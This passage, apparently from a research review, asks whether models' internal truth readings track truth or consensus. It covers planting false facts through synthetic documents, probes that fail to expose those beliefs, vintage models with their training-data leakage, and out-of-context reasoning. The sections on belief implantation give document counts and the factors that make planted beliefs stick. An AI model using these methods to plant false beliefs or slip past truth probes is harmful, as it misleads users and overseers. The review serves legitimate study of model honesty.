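For the standard test, Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on each edited model, using 200 true and false statements about which category a thing belongs to, such as whether an airline is a company. They then wrote 40 two-choice questions about each planted fact and used the probe to score both answers. The planted belief rate is the share of questions for which the probe classifies the planted answer as true and the real one as false.

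In a second, stricter test, the researchers planted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts they had not planted. They trained a probe to separate true from false on 59 of these 60 topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each topic. This "adversarial" probe is trained to find any direction that separates planted falsehoods from genuine facts. The planted true facts make it harder for the probe to succeed only by recognising synthetic training material.

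| Kind of planted claim | Example | Standard probe | Adversarial probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training text ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Mostly reads it as true | Fails to expose any of them |
| Earlier event that the training text contradicts | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Mostly reads it as true | Fails to expose three of five |
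| Technical falsehood that sounds plausible | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | Mostly reads it as true | Exposes it |
| Blatant falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often still reads it as false | Exposes it |

The first row is weak evidence of a changed belief, because nothing in the original training text contradicted those claims and many of them were already plausible to the unedited model. The second row is stronger evidence, because the model had presumably read reports of what really happened, yet a linear probe could not distinguish three of the five false versions from knowledge. After training on the documents, the standard probe also tended to classify the real version as false.

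A system prompt also reversed most of the standard probe readings, although the model stopped asserting the prompted claims when questioned. A single reading can therefore reflect a premise of the current conversation. Repeating the reading after the warning about false training helped distinguish prompted claims from those learned through document training, because the readings for prompted claims fell further.

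The adversarial results also need careful interpretation. When the researchers broke the probe's direction down into more interpretable features, some responded to conspiracy theories and false geography, as expected of a truth probe, but others responded to hypothetical scenarios or to things being normal and conventional. The synthetic documents use words of surprise much more often than ordinary web text does, so the probe may have flagged some claims because the documents presented them as astonishing. Slocum and colleagues therefore warn that a probe can distinguish a planted claim from genuine knowledge even if the model does not disbelieve the claim.

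Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, looked instead for internal signs that a model treats a claim as false. They used the Jacobian lens, which translates activations in the middle of the network into the words they make the model more likely to produce, and counted words such as "false" and "wrong". In Qwen3-8B, such words appeared in the lens output when the prompt contained false facts. After the model was trained on documents about one false fact, they no longer appeared for that fact but still appeared for others.

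They then trained a single model on documents about up to 10,000 facts, with each document preceded by its fact inside a special tag. After this training, when they put a new false fact in the tag without any documents about it, the falsity words hardly appeared. On simple questions about such facts, the model acted on the falsehood 86% of the time without citing the prompt, compared with 9% before the training. It still abandoned these facts more easily under pressure than a model trained on documents about them. The absence of internal signs of falsity is therefore poor evidence that a model firmly holds a belief.

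### Four worlds that cannot all be real

Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, taught copies of Qwen3-32B four incompatible claims about why people mostly use AI assistants: to help others, to advance their own legitimate goals, to simply get a task done, or to exploit someone. Each claim has its own set of 12,358 training documents, and the four sets were written from shared outlines. For example, a policy brief about literature reviews has four versions. In one the researchers are informing the public, and in another they are misleading their funders. Kumar and colleagues trained three copies of the model on each set, for a total of 12.

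They fitted the truth direction once, on the original Qwen3-32B, and applied it unchanged to all the others. A probe fitted on an edited model may partly adapt to whatever the training changed, and a fixed direction can't. They used statements about city locations and Spanish translations, both plain and negated, with a method from Bürger and colleagues (2024) that describes the activations for a statement as

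a = μ + τ · t_G + τ · p · t_P.

Here μ is the average for statements of that kind, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. A true plain statement therefore sits at μ + t_G + t_P and a true negated one at μ + t_G − t_P. The t_P part flips when a sentence contains "not", which is what misled many early probes. Kumar and colleagues scored claims along t_G alone and calculated

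own-world advantage = score of the model's own world − average score of the other three.

The world a model was trained on scored as truer than the other worlds, and this held for all four worlds. It also held for nine further claims about each world, so the effect was not limited to one proposition in different wordings. When the claims were negated, the score of the model's own world fell and the scores of the other worlds rose, as expected, in all 12 models. The fixed direction also still separated true from false statements about ordinary facts, with an AUC between 0.94 and 1.00 on held-out statements in every model.

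Each copy favoured the world described in its own documents, though at least three of these worlds are false. If the direction depended only on the facts about AI users, every copy should have favoured the same world. The four sets of documents shared their topics, genres and outlines, so the asserted motive is the obvious cause of the difference. This is the clearest evidence so far that text alone can move a truth direction, including one fitted before the model was trained on that text.

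The finding has two limits. An own-world advantage is a comparison between claims, so it doesn't establish that a model represents its world as firmly as it represents the location of Paris. The taught facts also conflict with little else the model has learned, because ordinary text rarely reveals a user's private motives and few other facts depend on which motive is most common.

The training affected the models' behavior. Those trained on documents describing a world of exploitative users attributed bad intent to 78% of harmless requests, while the others did so for at most 2%. Stated beliefs also shifted when these documents made up only 1% of the training tokens, or roughly 430,000 tokens. Models then endorsed that world's claims 64% of the time, compared with 13% after training on web text alone.

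### Errors that belong to a cue or a role

A model trained to give wrong answers can still encode the right ones. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen and Belrose (2023) trained models to make errors when a given name appears in the prompt. According to the summary in *Split Personality Training* (2026), linear probes recovered correct answers from the activations of these "quirky" models even when their outputs were wrong.

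The apparent contrast with the planted facts comes from a difference in training. A quirky model must still give the right answer whenever the name is absent, so the simplest change is to keep computing that answer and add a rule for what to output when the name appears. The small arithmetic network of Joshi and colleagues similarly computed both the true answer and the unreliable agent's. Synthetic documents don't attribute the falsehood to anyone in particular, so the model has no separate place to store it.

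Two further experiments by Slocum and colleagues support this explanation. In one, every document opened with a notice that it was synthetic and was meant to make a model believe something false. The notice weakened belief in blatant falsehoods but made little or no difference to belief in more plausible claims, even when it listed which parts were false. The models easily recognised such documents as untrustworthy when asked directly. In the other experiment, the researchers trained a model on conversations whose system prompt described the claims as false and instructed the model to pretend they were true. Once the researchers removed the prompt, the model no longer held the false claims. The researchers suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers.

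Tying a falsehood to a particular role therefore protects a model much more than warning that the text is false. This suggests that a model trained on human writing can absorb a myth from anonymous reference prose into its general picture of the world, and that a correction at the top of the page may not prevent this.

### Repetition or coherence

Repetition strengthened belief in the planted claims. Models usually came to believe them after somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and belief in the blatant falsehoods kept growing beyond that. Slocum and colleagues found that the apparent authority of the source mattered little. Replacing the invented people and institutions in their documents with famous ones, or removing them, had no strong effect. Replacing technical language with layman's terms weakened belief somewhat, but it also made many documents more generic, so the cause is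 unclear. Overall, these results fit poorly with a version of the consensus hypothesis in which trusted text counts for more, although Krasheninnikov and colleagues found a small effect when a source had a track record.

A simple count of assertions doesn't fit these results either. A large model's main training text runs to trillions of tokens, and it probably contains far more recipes with the right oven temperature than the 40,000 documents with the wrong one. In one transcript, Qwen3-32B's reasoning included the statement that 350°F is common advice, but it settled on 450°F, so the model could still report the majority view but no longer endorsed it. If its truth reading follows text, text from late in training must count for much more than earlier text.

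The effect of the 40,000 documents also varied widely between claims. Slocum and colleagues found that the probability the unedited model gave a false answer predicted how well the claim would take hold, explaining about 60% of the variation on most measures (r² near 0.6). The false Kansas election result took hold well, while the inverse cube law of gravity did badly. One explanation is that a false election result conflicts with some news reports, while a false law of gravity conflicts with orbits, tides and many worked problems in mechanics. On this view, the truth reading depends on how well a claim fits with everything else the model has learned, and not only on how often the claim is repeated.

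But the inverse square law may resist change simply because textbooks state it extremely often, rather than because of its connections to other facts. The probability a model assigns to an answer before the false training reflects both frequency and connections. To separate them, researchers could choose pairs of facts that the original training text states equally often, one isolated and one with many consequences, and then train the model on a false version of each. If the well-connected fact resisted better, coherence with other facts would explain part of the resistance.

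A coherent set of claims can also be false. A model that had absorbed a thoroughly worked-out false theory would resist correction for the same reason that Llama resists the inverse cube law. For microscope AI, the planted facts suggest that truth readings deserve the least trust on isolated technical claims, where a consistent set of papers could have determined the reading without contradicting anything else the model learned. Many open scientific questions probably involve such claims.

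### Why late training may differ from learning over a whole corpus

In these experiments, the network is trained on the false documents last, and almost nothing contradicts them because the web pages mixed in are about other subjects. During main training, the network has to predict a myth along with its corrections and the observations that conflict with it. Late training rewards only the false version, so it probably exaggerates how easily text can change a truth reading.

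The documents are also more consistent than most human error, since few real myths have had their contradictions deliberately removed. The researcher's description sets out in advance how the falsehood fits with related facts, and Slocum and colleagues found that consistency with this description mattered much more than realism. This matches the results from models trained from scratch, in which coherent errors persisted and random ones weakened.

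Training on a single subject also has side effects. Without precautions, the planted topic leaves a trace in the model's activations even on unrelated web text, and the model brings it up in conversations where it doesn't belong. Mixing in web pages and starting each synthetic document with a fixed tag reduced these effects, but some traces remained. The adversarial probe exposed more of the false recent events when its training left out the planted true facts, because it could then use signs of late training as well as signs of falsehood.

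Late training may also make a model more likely to treat anything as real. Sutradhar and Roger measured how strongly a model separates real things from fictional ones, such as Hogwarts or an invented mineral. Models trained on documents about a single false fact lost much of this ability. This loss could explain part of a planted claim's rise, but not all of it, because those models still marked other false facts as false.

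A planted claim also may not affect everything that a belief from main training would. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that training on documents that presented reward hacking (gaming a task's scoring) as compatible with good behaviour did not prevent the wider misalignment that reward hacking can cause.

A fairer test would include the same false documents in the main training corpus, along with documents that contradict them, and vary the proportion of false ones. Researchers could then see whether the truth reading changes once the false documents outnumber those that contradict them, or only once they also outweigh the indirect evidence.

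## Models trained only on text from before a given date

A vintage model is a language model trained only on text written before a chosen date. Its corpus contains the scientific errors of its time without the later corrections. In 1930, for example, physicists generally thought that atomic nuclei contain electrons, and they gave up this view only after the discovery of the neutron in 1932. Researchers can therefore give a model trained on text up to 1930 a claim that nearly every expert in its corpus accepted but that later science showed to be false.

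*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that telling a current model to answer as if its training had ended earlier does not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only causally connected to the question. For example, a model told that the year is 1928 might advise against buying shares because its training data covers the 1929 crash, even if its answer doesn't mention the crash.

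Hiding the names of people and theories helps keep a model from recognising a historical episode, but it can also remove most of the model's ability to do the task. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested an OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters on five pairs of competing explanations, three of them historical, asking which one in each pair was the reinterpretation. The model was right in 87% of 60 trials with the real names, but in 48% when every name was replaced, where guessing would give 50%. It still chose correctly every time between Einstein's relativity and Lorentz's aether theory, because the expression (1 − v²)^(−1/2) is recognisable whatever the symbols are called. A model trained only on text from before a historical episode could not recognise it in this way.

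### The main models

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained talkie-1930, the largest of the models below, on books, newspapers, journals, patents and case law (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). They set the cutoff at the end of 1930 because earlier works are out of copyright in the United States. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, whose corpus comes almost entirely from books in Harvard's library, and Ranke-4B, a family of models that a team of economic historians built with several cutoffs. Michael Hla trained GPT-1900 with physics in mind. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) did the same kind of work for classical Chinese, where most digitised books are undated.

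| Model | Parameters | Training text | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens, English | End of 1930 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens, English | 1913 |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | Several, from 1913 to 1946 |
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 22 billion tokens, English | 1900 |
| Lüshi-1840 | 0.98 billion | 1.28 billion characters, classical Chinese | 1840 |

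Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" of talkie, using the same architecture and amount of computation but text from the web. The twin scored higher on tests of knowledge, though removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models performed similarly on language understanding and numeracy. The developers caution on their code page, talkie-lm, that the two corpora also differ in subject matter, so a difference between the models may not be due to the date of the text.

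These models are weak by current standards. Their training text comes from scanning software that garbles many words, and Levine and colleagues found that models trained on such text learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning of the text raised this to about 70%. On the easier half of a school science test, where guessing would give about 25%, Luo and colleagues measured 56% for talkie, 43% for TypewriterLM and 37% for GPT-1900. A modern model with 4 billion parameters reached 77%.

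Models trained only on older text can still do some simple tasks with material far outside their corpus. Levine and colleagues showed one such model, talkie, a few example programs in Python, a programming language from the 1990s, and asked for new ones. Its correct answers were all one-line programs or small changes to an example. In the best case, talkie was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

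### Surprise at later events

To check that a cutoff holds, researchers measure how improbable a model finds descriptions of later events. The usual measure is

surprise = −log₂ P(text) / (length of the text in bytes).

The lower the probability a model assigns to a text, the higher its surprisal. A 100-byte sentence with a probability of 2⁻¹²⁰ has a surprisal of 1.2 bits per byte. Levine and colleagues measured Talkie's surprisal for nearly 5,000 events from a *New York Times* feature. It rose for events after 1930, most clearly for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues found a similar rise in several vintage models using 2,344 events from Wikipedia, while surprisal for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B stayed flat.

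Later texts may be harder to predict, so Liu took passages from Chinese annals compiled after the cutoff and divided Lüshi-1840's surprise on them by a modern model's. The ratio rose from 0.958 for events up to 1820 to 1.326 for events after 1840, a factor of 1.38. For four modern general-purpose models, the factor was between 0.99 and 1.01.

The model's surprisal began to rise before 1840, though, at about 1820, when the court chronicles that make up much of Liu's later material end. Liu also trained smaller models, and adding later court records to one model's corpus lowered the factor from 1.33 to 1.16. The measure therefore depends on which sources a corpus covers and can't establish a single cutoff year.

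The probability a model assigns to a sentence has little to do with whether the sentence is true. A model trained on text up to 1930 should assign a low probability to a sentence about neutrons because the word hardly occurs in its corpus, regardless of what its activations represent about the nucleus.

### How later text gets in

Leakage, the presence of later text in a vintage model's training data, is the main threat to any test of discovery. A model that learned the right answer from a leaked page gives the same output as one that worked it out. One version of talkie, asked who was president of the United States in 1936, named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed several New Deal laws. The finished 13-billion-parameter model also has some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

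Builders of these models have traced many of the routes.

| How later text gets in | Documented case |
|---|---|
| The library dates a periodical by the year it began | TypewriterLM described the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 |
| A program misreads a date | Liu's first program took the surname of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, for the Liang dynasty of the sixth century |
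| An editor adds notes to an old text | A Chinese medical classic in Liu's corpus still has 2,741 notes by its editor of 1924 |
| A modern translator renders an old work | A Polish corpus meant to end in 1918 contains 79 translations that are still in copyright |
| An AI system transcribes the scans | Levine and colleagues found that such systems insert modern facts, so they used older software |
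| A modern model grades the vintage model's chat answers | An earlier talkie came out of this training speaking in listicles |

Liu's first corpus was meant to stop at 1840, but it contained scattered twentieth-century material and very little text from after 1644. When given the reign names of the Qing emperors up to the one current in 1840, the model trained on this corpus continued with the next emperor's. Liu rebuilt the corpus and then searched it for later text, checking for signs that the cleaning rules had not used. The search found at least four late books and a number of late prefaces and notes. None of the surprise tests had exposed this contamination.

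In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) trained small models on Polish text from 1800 to 1918. Kocur found 13 scans from lending collections that were in fact modern editions still in copyright. The catalogue's date field had flagged none of them. Searching for modern vocabulary misses modern books that don't use it, and it can wrongly flag an old text, such as a 1908 loan agreement that gives 1968 as the year of the last repayment.

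Luo and colleagues estimated leakage by asking models about 1,744 historical events. The table uses their lenient standard, which requires some correct information beyond what the question gives. The last column is a rough calculation from their figures, assuming that a model recalls leaked events as often as events from before its cutoff.

| Model (chat version) | Earlier events recalled | Later events recalled | Implied share of later events in the corpus |
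|---|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| TypewriterLM | 20.3% | 0.6% | 3.0% |
| GPT-1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% | 1.5% |

A low leakage score thus partly reflects poor recall. Leaked events probably appear on fewer pages than earlier events, so the true shares may be higher still.

Even a small percentage of later text can amount to a lot of text. Kocur estimates that later material from one of the Polish sources makes up between 0.04% and 0.38% of the corpus. At the same rate, talkie's 260 billion tokens would include roughly 100 million to 1 billion tokens of later text. Slocum and colleagues used less text than that to plant false beliefs in a much larger model. The comparison overstates the danger because leaked text is scattered over every subject, but it means that a model can still learn a famous discovery from a corpus that is 99.9% clean.

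Leakage of later text into the training data mostly pushes a model towards the modern answer. It is therefore an unlikely explanation when a vintage model's truth reading matches the errors of its time, but the first explanation to rule out when the reading matches later science.

### GPT-1900 and superseded physics

Most published tests of vintage models cover events, but Hla tested GPT-1900 on physics. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, one of Hla's model cards, describes a version that Hla trained to work out why the nineteenth-century physics in its corpus could not explain experimental evidence for the photoelectric effect, black-body radiation or radioactive decay. In the photoelectric effect, light knocks electrons out of a metal, which Einstein explained in 1905 by proposing that light delivers its energy in packets. This version scored 0.58 on Hla's physics evaluation, and a later version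 did better.

The set-up helps the model a great deal. Physicists in 1900 faced many puzzling results, most of which did not lead to a new theory, and Hla selected the ones that did. The task also presupposes that the old physics fails, which was among the hardest things for physicists of the time to accept.

Reinforcement learning is another way modern knowledge can reach the model. The model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Today's designers of the scoring know about the photon, and if the scores favour answers that resemble Einstein's, training can teach the model the idea without adding any modern text to the corpus. A good score after such training is therefore weak evidence of what the model could infer from nineteenth-century text.

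Leakage is a problem here too. The version that scored 0.58 started from a base model trained on 22 billion tokens. According to another of Hla's cards, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard 22-billion-token base "includes some post-1900 data". Hla has also trained models from a base without that data, and their results would be more convincing.

Hla's sister model *GPT-1905*, whose corpus of about 40 billion tokens ends just before Einstein's 1905 papers, is the better starting point for relativity. Its answers are hard to score because the corpus covers Lorentz's electron theory. Lorentz had already worked out much of the mathematics of special relativity but kept the aether, so a model could write down the right formulas while still assuming the aether exists.

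An experiment with much older science has a similar difficulty. *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) used a model with 110 million parameters and a small corpus in which the Earth stands still at the centre of the universe. The model occasionally produced sentences close to the idea that the Earth moves, more often before its additional training on geocentric astronomy than after. But sentences that were clearly geocentric were also rare, at 3.3% of outputs before that training and 1.9% after, so the model hardly had a consistent astronomy of either kind. The model could also, in principle, have copied the idea of a moving Earth, since ancient astronomers such as Ptolemy discussed it in order to reject it. The researchers say that the results do not show a model reasoning its way to a Sun-centred system.

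### A truth direction inside a vintage model

All of these tests examine what vintage models write. No one appears to have published a test that fits a truth direction to a vintage model's activations and then applies it to claims about the aether, miasma or continental drift. This experiment needs only existing models and methods, and it would separate truth from expert consensus in a way that tests on current models can't.

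Researchers would have to fit the probe on the vintage model's own activations, because activations differ between networks and training on modern text changes where a model places old concepts. *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?* (2025), a study in economic history, argues that a model trained on modern text would place "phlogiston" and "ether" far from other scientific terms, although earlier scientists treated them as equally valid.

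The procedure could run as follows.

1. Fit a probe on statements that nobody disputed at the cutoff date or disputes now. Sturgeon and colleagues used 800 true and 800 false statements for their probe, but such lists need checking against the period. In 1913, for instance, Baghdad was in the Ottoman Empire.
2. Test the probe on other undisputed subjects and on negated statements. If it fails there, its readings on old science mean nothing.
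3. Collect claims that specialists accepted at the cutoff date, some of which later science upheld and some of which it overturned. Do the same for claims that specialists rejected.
4. Match the claims in each group for how often the corpus asserts and denies them, how confident specialists were, and how the sentences are worded.
5. Read the probe on all of them, and repeat the whole procedure on a modern model of similar size, where the correct claims should score higher.

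The choice of claims depends on the cutoff. The aether suits GPT-1900 because most physicists accepted it in 1900, though it had lost most of its defenders by 1930. Continental drift suits talkie-1930 because Alfred Wegener had proposed it in 1912 and most geologists rejected it until the 1960s. Miasma, the theory that bad air causes diseases such as cholera, needs a much earlier cutoff because the germ theory had largely replaced it by 1900. TimeCapsuleLLM, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, has a more suitable cutoff, but it answered none of Luo and colleagues' questions correctly by their stricter standard, so it is probably too weak to have a usable truth direction.

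A single probe result would be weak evidence about whether a model encodes the world or human beliefs about it. Suppose the probe in talkie-1930 classifies "Human cells contain 48 chromosomes" as true. Specialists believed this from the 1920s until 1956, when better preparations showed 46. The text of 1930 probably held too little evidence to correct the number, so this result would not count against the truth hypothesis. A result on continental drift would be more informative, because Wegener had already published evidence of matching fossils and rock formations from both sides of the Atlantic, though most specialists were unconvinced.

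The informative quantities are therefore two differences between matched groups:

U = average score of accepted claims later upheld − average score of accepted claims later overturned

V = average score of rejected claims later vindicated − average score of rejected claims that are still rejected

| Hypothesis | U and V | When the passage imitates Wegener |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Above zero, mainly where the corpus holds evidence against the specialists | The score for drift stays the same |
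| Consensus, expert version | Near zero, because specialists agreed equally on both groups | The score for drift stays low |
| Consensus, majority version | Near zero, because the claims are equally common in the text | The score for drift stays low |
| Writer | Near zero for a typical writer of the period | The score for drift rises |

To tell the two versions of the consensus hypothesis apart, researchers would add claims on which specialists and ordinary writers of the period disagreed. Researchers would find these claims in newspapers and scientific journals in the same corpus.

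The test needs a fair number of cases. If the probe has no ability to tell upheld from overturned claims, its AUC is 0.5, with a standard error of about

√[(n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12 · n₁ · n₂)],

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups. With 100 claims in each, the standard error is 0.041, and an AUC of 0.60 would stand out clearly. With 30 in each it is 0.075, and the same result could easily be chance. Ten sentences about the aether count as roughly one case, because a model that is right about one of them will tend to be right about the rest.

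Matching for the specialists' confidence is the hardest step. Scientists had often published doubts about theories that were later rejected, so a probe that only tracks how firmly a claim was asserted in print would give a positive U without going beyond consensus. Historians could rate how contested each claim was at the time, and researchers could check whether the probe predicts later rejection better than those ratings do. Even a probe that only tracks published doubts might be useful for microscope AI, since no single scientist can read every doubt that others have expressed.

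A positive result could also come from later text leaking into the training corpus. Searching the corpus for "plate tectonics" would miss a modern geology chapter that avoids the term. A better check is to train copies of the model with known amounts of later geology added and measure how much it takes to raise the score for continental drift. Another is to compare scores across the Ranke-4B family, whose cutoffs, from 1913 to 1946, all fall before geologists accepted drift. A score that rose gradually as evidence accumulated would fit inference from that evidence, while a sudden jump between neighbouring cutoffs would suggest that a few later documents had leaked in.

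A negative result would be harder to interpret in a weak model. Vicidomini's figures suggest that probes work less well on facts a model has barely learned, and TypewriterLM's collection of Royal Society papers makes up only 0.13% of its corpus, although its books also include science. Recent models are trained on far more scientific text, so researchers could run the same test on one of them, using a finding overturned after its training ended. But scientists overturn only a few findings in any one year, doubts about them often circulate before the formal correction, and the correction may itself be wrong.

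## Whether models can reach facts that no training text states

A model trained on text can go beyond what any one of its sources contains in at least three ways. It can average out individual writers' mistakes, combine facts from different documents, or infer new facts by reasoning. Most of the evidence comes from what models write, though, and a scientist can only find a new fact with a probe if the model's activations also encode it.

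### Averaging out individual errors

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained small language models on written records of online chess games between players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500, depending on the model. The models learned to predict the next character of each record, without seeing a board, being given the rules or being rewarded for winning. When the researchers made the 1000 and 1300 models choose moves with almost no randomness, both reached a rating of about 1500.

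The gain depends on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choices are. In its usual form, temperature changes the probability of move *i* from p(i) to

p′(i) = p(i)^(1/τ) / Σ p(j)^(1/τ),

where τ is the temperature and the sum runs over all moves. Suppose 40% of players find the good move in some position and the rest split evenly between two blunders. At τ = 1 the model copies these frequencies and plays the good move 40% of the time. At τ = 0.1 it plays it 90% of the time, because a low temperature favours the most common choice. In effect, the players vote on each move. Zhang and colleagues prove that without this step, a perfect imitator of a mixture of players does no better on average than the best of them, provided that all players are equally likely to face each position.

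The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform them. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in this group's moves. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 does not resemble a 2000 player in the same way. Players rated 1500 mostly miss the same things, and a vote cancels only independent errors, as in the jury example. Zhang and colleagues also caution that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

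In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found the same effect with invented facts. They simulated 100 writers who each knew a random 20% of the facts and got the others wrong in different ways. A model trained on their text answered more than 80% of the questions correctly. On a typical question, about 20 writers gave the right answer, while the other 80 gave many different wrong ones.

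Averaging fails when writers share a misconception, but specialists can make up for this if they write mostly about what they know. In another experiment, each simulated writer knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, concentrated in particular fields, and tended not to write about the rest. With enough writers, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect. Abreu and colleagues describe this as selecting the right expert, but the model may have succeeded without recognising experts, because uninformed writers mostly stayed silent and so the right answer was usually the most frequent one. A model could likewise get the knuckle question right if rheumatologists wrote more about knuckles than believers in the myth did. The corpus-majority version of the consensus hypothesis also predicts such successes, so they are not evidence against it.

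### Combining scattered facts

Suppose one document gives a singer's birthplace and another names that town's mayor. Together they imply who is mayor of the singer's birthplace, even if no document states it. Abreu and colleagues tested a small Llama model on such combinations, where no simulated writer knew both facts. The model recalled nearly all the separate facts but completed only 34% of the combinations, compared with 20% for a shortcut based on word statistics. When it could write out the intermediate step, it completed more than 60%.

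This is a problem for reading knowledge from activations, because a linear probe can find the combined fact only if the network has already put the two halves together. In this experiment, the network often did so only after writing down the first half. A model's activations may therefore lack even simple consequences of what it has learned.

Larger models can sometimes infer a fact during training without writing out any reasoning. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 further on distances between known cities and "City 50337", which was Paris. One example gave its distance from Sydney as 16,900 km. Three such distances, each from a different city, are generally enough to locate it. None of the added training documents gave the city's name or country. All the known cities were at least 2,000 km away, and the researchers added noise to the distances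 so that the model could not match them to memorised figures.

The experiment used five hidden cities, with about 5,000 training examples for each. After training, the model correctly named the city behind a code name 56% of the time, and it also answered questions about the local food. It showed essentially no such ability when up to 200 of the examples were placed in the prompt instead, without further training or written reasoning. This suggests that the model worked out the location during training rather than while answering the question.

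Four other tasks gave mixed results. After training on single coin flips, GPT-3.5 had some success at distinguishing coins that landed heads 70% of the time from those that did so 80% of the time, which requires combining more than a hundred flips. After training on pairs of inputs and outputs, it could write down many simple functions, such as *x* + 14, but struggled with more complicated ones. It did poorly when the training data contained no name for the hidden function. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the researchers compared them, and Meta's Llama 3 gave similar results on the one task they repeated with it. Treutlein and colleagues still describe the ability as unreliable.

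Later work has extended the finding to models' own behavior. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes models that could output "I am risky" after training on examples of risky choices. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) cites a model that could describe its code as insecure after training on insecure code. Krasheninnikov and colleagues observed that a model learns more from sources with a good record, and *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) suggests that the same kind of inference explains this.

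In all these cases, the hidden fact connects a new name or habit to something the model had already learned about. City 50337, for example, was a new name for Paris, which had appeared in earlier training text. These experiments don't test whether a model can infer a fact that requires a concept found nowhere in the text, as the unknown cause of a disease might. The inference also depends on the accuracy of the documents. If all the distances came from one faulty table, the model would presumably infer the wrong city, just as models trained from scratch learned coherent errors.

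The city experiment would be a good test for probes. Researchers could repeat it with an open model, fit a location probe like Gurnee and Tegmark's on ordinary place names, and apply it to "City 50337". If the probe returned coordinates near Paris, the activations would contain a fact that no document stated.

Combining real scientific papers is harder to evaluate. In *GIANTS*, He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave models summaries of two papers and asked for the main idea of a later paper that built on both. Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 10 for similarity to the real idea. Qwen3-4B, a small model, averaged 4.75, and Google's much larger Gemini 3 Pro did about as well. Training the small model on this task raised its score to 34% above Gemini's. But an AI system that had read the later paper chose the two earlier ones, and knowing which papers to combine may be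 a large part of the discovery. A model can also score well by guessing what researchers will publish next, even if their idea turns out to be wrong.

### Predicting the results of experiments

Predicting results that scientists have not yet published is a more direct test. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduced BrainBench, a set of 200 abstracts from the 2023 volume of the *Journal of Neuroscience*. Each comes with a version that has a changed outcome, for instance "increases" instead of "decreases". The task is to pick the original. A model's choice was the version with the lower perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is per token.

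The 15 models averaged 81.4% accuracy, while 171 neuroscientists averaged 63.4%. Restricting the human answers to those with the highest self-rated expertise raised the human average only to 66.2%. The models were more accurate when the difference in perplexity was larger. Models without chat training did better than their chat versions, which gives some support to studying a network before its developers turn it into an assistant.

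Memorisation doesn't seem to explain the models' accuracy. The researchers found no statistical sign of it, and the models did no better on abstracts from early 2023, which were more likely to have circulated as drafts. It is less clear what the models relied on. Their accuracy fell sharply when they saw only the sentences containing a study's result, so they were using the background and methods. It also fell when the researchers replaced other sentences with ones from the same subfield. But authors write the background after they know the outcome, and may choose an opening that leads up to it. A model could pick the right version by matching the ending to the opening, without being able to predict an experiment's outcome from its design.

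In a follow-up experiment, reported in *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024) trained small models from scratch on twenty years of neuroscience papers, some on the normal text and others on the same text spelled backwards. The backward models did as well on BrainBench as the forward ones, and the largest models of both kinds beat the human experts. They conclude that such models are general pattern learners and poor models of how people process language.

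The result says less about shallow cues than it may seem to. The probability of a whole text can be built up from either end:

P(methods, results) = P(methods) · P(results | methods) = P(results) · P(methods | results).

Two models that had perfectly learned the relation between methods and results would therefore make the same choices, whether they read forwards or backwards. Reading backwards shows that the pattern does not depend on human reading order, but it does not show whether the pattern is in brains or in how neuroscientists write.

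The correct answer on BrainBench is the result that a journal published. Some published findings don't hold up, and a model that had learned which results neuroscientists expect and report would score well on those too. Researchers could test for this by collecting abstracts whose findings later failed to replicate. If the models preferred the published versions of these as strongly as they prefer findings that held up, they would be predicting what neuroscientists report rather than how the brain works.

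Models have less of an advantage over experts on harder tests. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology published after March 2025. Specialists described each set-up, and many questions asked for a number or an explanation instead of a choice between two texts. Models available around the end of 2025 got 14% to 26% right, and human experts about 20%. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on the outcomes they rated least predictable to about 80% on those they rated most predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20% however confident they said they were. In BrainBench, models were more accurate when they were more confident, but the researchers measured confidence from the models' probabilities instead of asking for it.

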